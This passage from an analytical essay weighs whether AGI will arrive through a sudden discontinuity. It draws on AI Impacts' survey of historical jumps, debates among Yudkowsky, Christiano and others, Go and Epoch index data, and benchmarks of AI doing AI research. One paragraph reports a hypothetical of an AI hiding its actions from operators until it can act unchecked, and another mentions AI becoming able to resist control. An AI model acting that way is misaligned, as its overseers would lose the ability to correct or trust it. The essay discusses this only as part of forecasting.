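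- **Forecasters' biases.** If people usually exaggerate how different new technologies are from old ones, they may be doing so with AGI.

Bensinger answered that you can learn almost nothing about a bomb's power from the rarity of great insights. There may be both an easy and a hard route to nuclear weapons, but the yield on either depends on how the weapons work. He also thought that a person in 1800 would do better to use rough physics than to correct for one possible bias and then for another in the opposite direction.

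His answer about insight works better for bombs than for AI. A bomb's yield doesn't depend on how its designers came to understand fission. But if people reach AGI through many small improvements, they will probably build a series of weaker systems first, and "sudden" largely means arriving without such systems. A small improvement could still cross a threshold, so Ngo's point is evidence against a jump but doesn't rule one out.

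There is also some direct evidence of the bias Ngo had in mind. Grace reported that suggested jumps often turned out not to be discontinuous, and that innovations with a revolutionary reputation often produced no jump her team could find. A comment on *a prior for technological discontinuities* compared the eight technologies that both Sempere and AI Impacts studied. Sempere marked seven as plausible big jumps and one as a possible medium one, but AI Impacts found jumps in three. However, Grace's team also found many jumps where they weren't looking, so people's impressions can err in both directions.

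Karnofsky had a different worry about giving up the base rate. If he gave more than a 5% chance to the kind of jump that Bensinger and Yudkowsky described, he didn't see how to avoid doing the same for countless start-ups that say they are about to transform an industry. Their stories also sound plausible in detail and depend on facts about some physical domain. He cited Peter Thiel, an investor who has made a great deal of money but has also backed many companies with grand plans for physical technologies. As far as Karnofsky knew, none had come close to achieving them. The only reply he could give on Bensinger's behalf was that general intelligence is "different".

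Karnofsky's objection shows that every invention depends on some unknown physical fact, so such a fact is not by itself a reason to raise an estimate. A critic needs evidence that applies to AGI but not to a typical start-up. Human intelligence may be such evidence, because humans can already do what AGI is meant to do, and no start-up has a comparable example in another species.

Yudkowsky had a matching complaint about gradualist reasoning, which seemed to him to predict that Apple could have found a successor 90% as good as Steve Jobs. He had heard that Jobs looked for one and failed. He asked what rule decided where gradualism applies. Christiano said he expected progress in technology to resemble past progress in technology, which implies nothing about how much people differ. Shulman added that ordinary data on ability and income already give reason to expect large gaps at the very top.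 These replies deal with Jobs, but Yudkowsky's request for a rule is fair, and the closest his opponents came to offering one was "things that many people are trying hard to improve".

### New principles among the ten jumps

If new physics would justify a large update, it matters how many of the ten large robust discontinuities involved a new principle. The sizes below are from AI Impacts and are measured in years of progress at the earlier rate.

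| Event | Size in years | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons | about 7,000 | Nuclear fission, a recent discovery |
| Ceramic superconductor | 140 | A surprising new family of materials |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 2,085 | A method already in use on land |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1,335 | The same method |
| Pyramid of Djoser | over 1,000 | Building in stone on a colossal scale |
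| First intercontinental missile | about 500 | Rockets with a longer range |
| *Great Eastern* | about 400 | A much larger ship |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 351 | Aeroplanes with a longer range |
| Paris Gun | 227 | A gun built for distance at the expense of accuracy |
| George Washington Bridge | over 100 | A suspension bridge with an unusually thin deck |

Nuclear weapons are the only clear case of a new principle and also the largest jump. The superconductor is a reasonable second case, since physicists had thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, and the new ceramics went far beyond that. But the first of these ceramics, in 1986, was only 26 years ahead of an uneven trend. The large jump came a year later, from another ceramic in the same family. The bridge is harder to classify. Its designer relied on a new and unconfirmed theory that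 a long deck needs less stiffening because its own weight steadies it, which is a new design principle but not new physics.

So at least seven of the ten large jumps happened without a new principle, which makes Shah's and Bensinger's test less decisive than they both assumed. If AGI involves nothing like new physics, there is one less reason to expect a jump, but the base rate should hardly fall, because it comes mostly from technologies that didn't either.

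AI Impacts found no large jump from some technologies based on new principles. Penicillin did not reduce American deaths from syphilis by even ten years' worth of progress at the earlier rate in a single jump. The previous drug already worked, though it was terrible to take, and deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been widely used. AI Impacts also thought radio was unlikely to have caused a jump in message speed. Lasers drove much of the later growth in the intensity of artificial light, but the only jump in that trend came from flashes in argon gas.

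None of this gives a reliable rate of jumps for technologies based on new principles. To get one, somebody would have to list such technologies without regard to how they turned out and then check each for jumps, whereas AI Impacts began with suspected jumps. Grace glanced at a list of scientific advances and counted about 70 in the twentieth century that seemed comparable to the new superconductors. She couldn't tell whether basic science is especially prone to jumps or there is so much of it that a couple of jumps were bound to appear.

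The missile and the transatlantic flight support Bensinger without depending on new physics. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years before they could fly far enough to cross the Atlantic, so by the time they could set a record for the crossing, they were already several times faster than ships. The jump was even easier to foresee with ballistic missiles. An unpowered object must travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the ocean at all, so the first missile to do it had to be far faster than any aeroplane of the time. Grace notes that someone watching rockets improve could plausibly have predicted this. Knowing how missiles work would have been much more useful to that person than a base rate. But this knowledge was specific and included the threshold and its consequences, and it would have helped very little to be told only that missiles were a new kind of weapon.

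### Weakening a base rate and voiding it

New evidence should move a base rate according to Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a jump by how many times more likely the evidence is if a jump is coming than if it isn't.

As an illustration, a prior of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Evidence that is four times as likely if a jump is coming as if one isn't raises the odds to 4 to 19, or about 17%. Reaching 50% would take evidence that is 19 times as likely. Sempere's move from 10% to about 30% for AI implies evidence that is nearly four times as likely. A critic can therefore raise the estimate a great deal while still using the base rate, and how far it rises depends on the prior and the strength of the evidence.

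Doubt about the reference class needs a different calculation. Let *w* be the probability that the class applies to AGI, and suppose, again only for illustration, that the estimate would be 5% if it does and 50% if it doesn't. Then:

chance of a jump = *w* × 5% + (1 − *w*) × 50%

The chance is 9.5% if *w* is 0.9 and 27.5% if *w* is 0.5. The base rate has no effect only if *w* is zero, which requires certainty that past technologies are irrelevant to AGI. Bensinger's examples justify lowering *w*, but not to zero, because an unknown common cause remains possible.

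The result depends mostly on the assumed 50%, which supplies 25 of the 27.5 percentage points when *w* is 0.5. If the estimate without the class were 10%, the answer would be 7.5%, and doubting the class would hardly matter. A critic who rejects the base rate therefore has to argue separately for the alternative estimate, without counting AGI's novelty twice, once as a reason to distrust the class and again as evidence of a jump.

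Even people who rely heavily on the history of technology leave room for this kind of doubt. Shah said his reasons for expecting smooth progress would take him well below 5% if he ignored the possibility that he was wrong. Christiano's estimates are higher, at 30% for a fast takeoff by his economic test and 10 to 20% for Yudkowsky's more extreme future.

These are probabilities of a fast takeoff, so they can't be compared directly with a 5% chance of a jump. Christiano didn't derive them from a survey. He first said the economic test was set to be faster than any plausible historical precedent, but a commenter pointed out that AI Impacts had found two precedents, around the time of the agricultural revolution, in one set of estimates of world output. Christiano conceded the point and corrected his description, though he doubted the estimates. He also didn't regard 10 to 20% as a confident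 dismissal of Yudkowsky's view, since he gave about the same probability to other strange possibilities. The upper end of that range is not far from the 25% that Bensinger said wouldn't have surprised him.

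## Whether AGI is new in a way that produces jumps

The simplest reason to expect a jump from AGI is that the first one will raise the number of AGIs above zero for the first time. AI Impacts left such first-of-a-kind measures out of its survey because every invention has them. For example, when the scooter maker Xootr began production, the number of Xootr scooters went from zero to one. That counts as infinitely many years of progress, but almost nobody cares about the number of Xootr scooters.

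### Starting high

In 2018 AI Impacts considered a more serious version of this argument, which it called "starting high". The first roller coaster raised the number of roller coasters from zero to one, but it also set the first record for the joy caused by a roller coaster. If inventions create new measures like this, the survey ignored them, so nobody knows how high their first values tend to be. Some start high. The first aeroplane was 40 feet wide, and the width of aeroplanes did not have to grow gradually from near zero to reach that size. AGI would be an especially new kind of technology, so it might start high on measures that matter to society.

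AI Impacts replied that anything important would also show up as a jump in some older, broader measure. If AGI suddenly had a new trait that could revolutionise the economy, people's ability to turn resources into profit would also jump, and people have had that ability for as long as they have traded. If the reply is right, the survey's base rate covers every important first-of-a-kind jump.

Several cases in the survey fit the reply. Balloons were a new kind of machine, and AI Impacts estimates that one that rose to 4,000 metres in 1784 was 1,032 years ahead of the altitude trend. The first Atlantic telegraph cable showed up in message speed. But nuclear weapons showed up clearly only in energy per weight, so someone watching the broader measure of energy per dollar could have missed them. The reply works only if people are watching the right broad measure, which is much easier to pick in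 hindsight.

According to AI Impacts, the reply would be weaker if a technology had started high on an important measure without causing a jump in any broader one, or if historical data showed that the technologies that became most valuable tended to start high. AI Impacts knew of no such pattern, but had not searched for one. It added that a weak version of general intelligence is clearly possible, because humans are themselves a lesser form of it than an ideal AGI would be.

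One possible counterexample comes from arguments Yudkowsky made in 2021. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has a reason to behave well and wait, while one that can hide everything has a reason to act. The difference would not show up in profits. He also expected regulation and slow adoption to keep weaker AI from changing the economy much, so output would stay on trend until an AI could bypass human institutions altogether. The reply could fail this way because there is no long record of how well machines can deceive people. But the scenario is hypothetical, and no past technology has behaved like this.

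### Thresholds and copies

A technology's usefulness may jump even if the technology itself improves smoothly. For example, boats can get gradually better until one can reach the next island. AI Impacts responded by imagining a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel at 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so bullet speed might jump while value for money hardly changed.

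The gun example depends on people seeing the threshold coming and wanting to cross it. That assumption is reasonable for the threshold at which AI becomes profitable, but much less so for the one at which AI becomes able to resist control, which few developers would spend money to reach.

A related argument is that human-level ability is itself a threshold. People do most of the world's work, so if AI went from slightly worse than people to slightly better, a great deal could change at once. AI Impacts thought this argument weak because people differ widely in skill and a machine's advantage differs from task to task, so AI would overtake people gradually.

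AGI would be cheap to copy, but so is all software. When a new audio player is copied to many machines, it usually replaces one that was only slightly worse. AI Impacts argued that, in the same way, a million copies of an AGI would mostly replace a million copies of something nearly as good. Copying could make an existing jump much bigger, but it is hard to see how it could cause one.

### Feedback and the nuclear pile

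People who call AGI unprecedented most often point to its potential to improve itself. Human brains have produced nearly all technology, but that technology has done little to improve them. If AI does AI research, each advance makes the next one easier. AI Impacts pointed out that each step would be only a little faster than the one before, so this would not strictly be a discontinuity. If the steps sped up enough, though, the result would look much like a discontinuity.

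AI Impacts answered that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely become fast or large enough to dominate the world. This is another base rate, but a weaker one than the survey's, because AI Impacts did not list or count any loops. It said that its view could change if it saw a quantitative model implying very fast growth or a strong reason to expect this loop to be unusually fast and persistent.

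Christiano's answer was that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky objected that "before" might mean a month or even an hour, and compared self-improvement to a nuclear pile, an early kind of reactor. When a neutron splits an atom, it releases more neutrons, which may split others. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. After *n* generations:

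number of neutrons = starting number × *k*ⁿ

Raising *k* by 0.2%, from 0.999 to 1.001, turns a reaction that dies out into one that explodes. After 10,000 generations, only about one neutron in 22,000 is left at 0.999, while at 1.001 each original neutron has become about 22,000.

This shows that nearly identical systems can have completely different outcomes, but not that the change is quick. At a factor of 1.001, neutrons take about 693 generations to double in number. That takes very little time in a pile, where each generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second. If each generation of AI took a month to build, the same factor would give one doubling in about 58 years. For AI to take off quickly, its factor must rise well above 1 or its generations must be very short. Yudkowsky had reasons to expect AI to move quickly, such as its ability to experiment on copies of its own code, but those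 reasons come from how AI works and don't depend on the comparison with the pile.

The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed this exchange in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). He found the comparison confusing because AI has nothing like the loss of neutrons, so any AI that can keep improving itself is past the threshold in some sense. He imagined Elon Musk with an editable computer for a brain and unlimited time. If Musk needs a year to find a change that raises his IQ by one point, the next might take longer because he has already made the easiest discovery, or less time because he is now smarter.

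A common economic model of research shows what decides between these. If *S* is the quality of AI software and *R* is the research effort, then:

rate of improvement = *S*^(1−β) × *R*

Here β measures how much harder research gets as the software improves. If AI does the research, *R* grows with *S*, for example as *S*^α. Growth is faster than exponential if α is larger than β, and slower if α is smaller. So there is a threshold at α = β, but a system just above it speeds up only gradually.

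Christiano gave a rough schedule for a simple case in which AI can fully substitute for human researchers. AI output doubles once a year until AI takes over the research, then doubles in six months, then in three, and so on. The intervals after the takeover add up to only twelve months. Physical limits would interrupt this schedule, but no step in it needs to be a jump.

Yudkowsky could answer that partial automation is impossible because only a fully general AI can do serious research. Alexander doubted this, because interns in some laboratories do much of the work but still need a professor for the hardest problems. He thought Yudkowsky had to assume a long period in which better AI hardly helps research, followed by a sudden leap, and he saw no particular evidence for that pattern. I think he was right to ask for evidence, though people would also have little time to respond if a few intermediate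 systems came in quick succession.

### Chess, images and Go

If AI is unusually prone to jumps, its history should contain some. Neither of the survey's two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, had a jump of ten years or more. The chess ratings ran from 1984 to 2018 and included a jump of slightly over five years in 2007. In image recognition, AI Impacts found no jump that large for AlexNet, the neural network that won the contest in 2012 and helped to start the deep-learning boom, whether it used the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse.

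AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, is a harder case. Yudkowsky treated it as a clear break with the past, and in 2021 Christiano tried to estimate the size of that break. Go programs had improved by about one "stone", a unit of playing strength, each year from 1980 to 2015. He put AlphaGo's stronger successor five or six years ahead of that trend.

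Yudkowsky suspected that counting in stones made the leap look small, so Christiano tried Elo ratings, which are based on game results. The successor was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, and earlier programs had gained about 200 points a year. At that rate the gain would have taken 16 years, but it took about five, which put the successor 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano subtracted at least two years for extra computing power and allowed for inflated ratings, but his final best guess was still about ten years.

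That is right at AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity. AI Impacts had heard that AlphaZero, a later program that also played chess, was a discontinuity, but had not investigated the claim. It said that one substantial jump in recent AI, on a measure people had already worked to improve, would make it expect more jumps around AGI. The effect would be larger than adding one jump to the count would justify, because the jump would also suggest that the popular expectation of sudden AI progress had some basis.

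The jump in Go probably justifies a small update of that kind. But few people had worked seriously on computer Go, so the jump also fits Christiano's view that big jumps mostly happen in uncrowded fields. If the lack of crowding fully explains the jump, AlphaGo is a poor guide to a field where several rich companies are competing.

### A fast trend with small jumps

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, to mid-2026, the best score rose by about 14 points a year. Non-reasoning models had improved by about 6 points a year. In an earlier study, Epoch AI looked for such an acceleration in four measures of ability, including the index and the length of task that AI can complete. It found an acceleration in the index and in some of the other measures.

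The change of pace was much clearer than any jump. The reasoning model o1 scored about 143 in December 2024, when the older trend would have given about 134. That put it more than a year ahead of the trend, far short of ten years, but progress then continued at over twice the old rate. This resembles the pattern Grace noticed in other technologies, where jumps and changes of pace often occurred together.

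Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, beating the previous record of 169. At 14 points a year, that five-point gain equals about four months of progress, and AI Impacts' formula would then subtract the time since the previous record. Epoch AI's September projection for that week was 168, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174, so the model was about five months ahead of the trend line and near the top of the range. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 times that the record has passed from one company to another since March 2023, which fits Christiano's picture of a crowded industry.

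For a ten-year discontinuity, a single model would have to gain about 140 points:

14 points a year × 10 years = 140 points

Progress from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Fable 5.2 comes to only about 48 points. A single release could therefore gain as much as the whole industry did in those three and a half years and still not count as a discontinuity. AI Impacts' threshold suits ships and bridges, for which ten years of progress was often modest, but an AI takeoff could be extremely fast without crossing it. Someone who wants to know how much warning people will get should ask about months of progress as well as decades.

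People also can't tell from a smooth index which score is dangerous. In a discussion that Alexander describes, the writer Gwern Branwen pointed out that people hadn't been able to tell in advance from GPT-3's error at predicting text which abilities would appear. Alexander imagined an error score that falls by one each year, where AI is useless at 80 and able to take over the world at 79. Christiano answered that he was also willing to predict gradual progress in jobs done or money earned, and that Yudkowsky should propose other measures if he thought those were the wrong ones. That is a fair challenge, but it leaves open where on the index the important abilities begin.

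### AI doing AI research

There is now some direct evidence of how much AI contributes to AI research, which nobody could measure in 2018. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI designs experiments and interprets the results on eight new research tasks, such as choosing training data and defending models against hostile prompts. It compares AI models with 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Experts and models had the same limits on computing and time, and sent their experiments to the same AI coder so that differences in programming skill didn't matter.

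Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, meaning it could reach the same score with less than half the experimental computing. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that pace was steady, the best models took three months to go from half the best experts' efficiency to matching it, and less than four more to reach 2.3 times it. Mediocre AI researchers did come first, as Christiano predicted, but on this measure they were mediocre only briefly. The models' final scores, as opposed to their efficiency, showed no break in trend.

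Researchers have to choose what to study as well as design experiments for a given problem. In August 2026, Anthropic tested AI models on this choice with TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals in which the model picks the better proposal in each pair. Anthropic estimated that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time, and the models did worse. Researchers' preferences are a less reliable standard than an experiment's score, but the result suggests that AI is weaker at choosing what to study than at studying it efficiently.

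The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives more weight to the speed-up. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), every author expected that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress substantially. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research. In 2018, AI Impacts asked for this kind of evidence about a feedback loop, although the estimate supports a fast takeoff much more than a discontinuity.

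In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The two benchmarks fit that description, since *TasteVal* scores results and TASTE requires judgement.

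How much this gap slows the feedback loop depends on how much of the work it affects. If choosing what to study takes a fifth of a project's time and people still have to do it, the project can go at most five times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. That limit disappears once AI can also choose well what to study.
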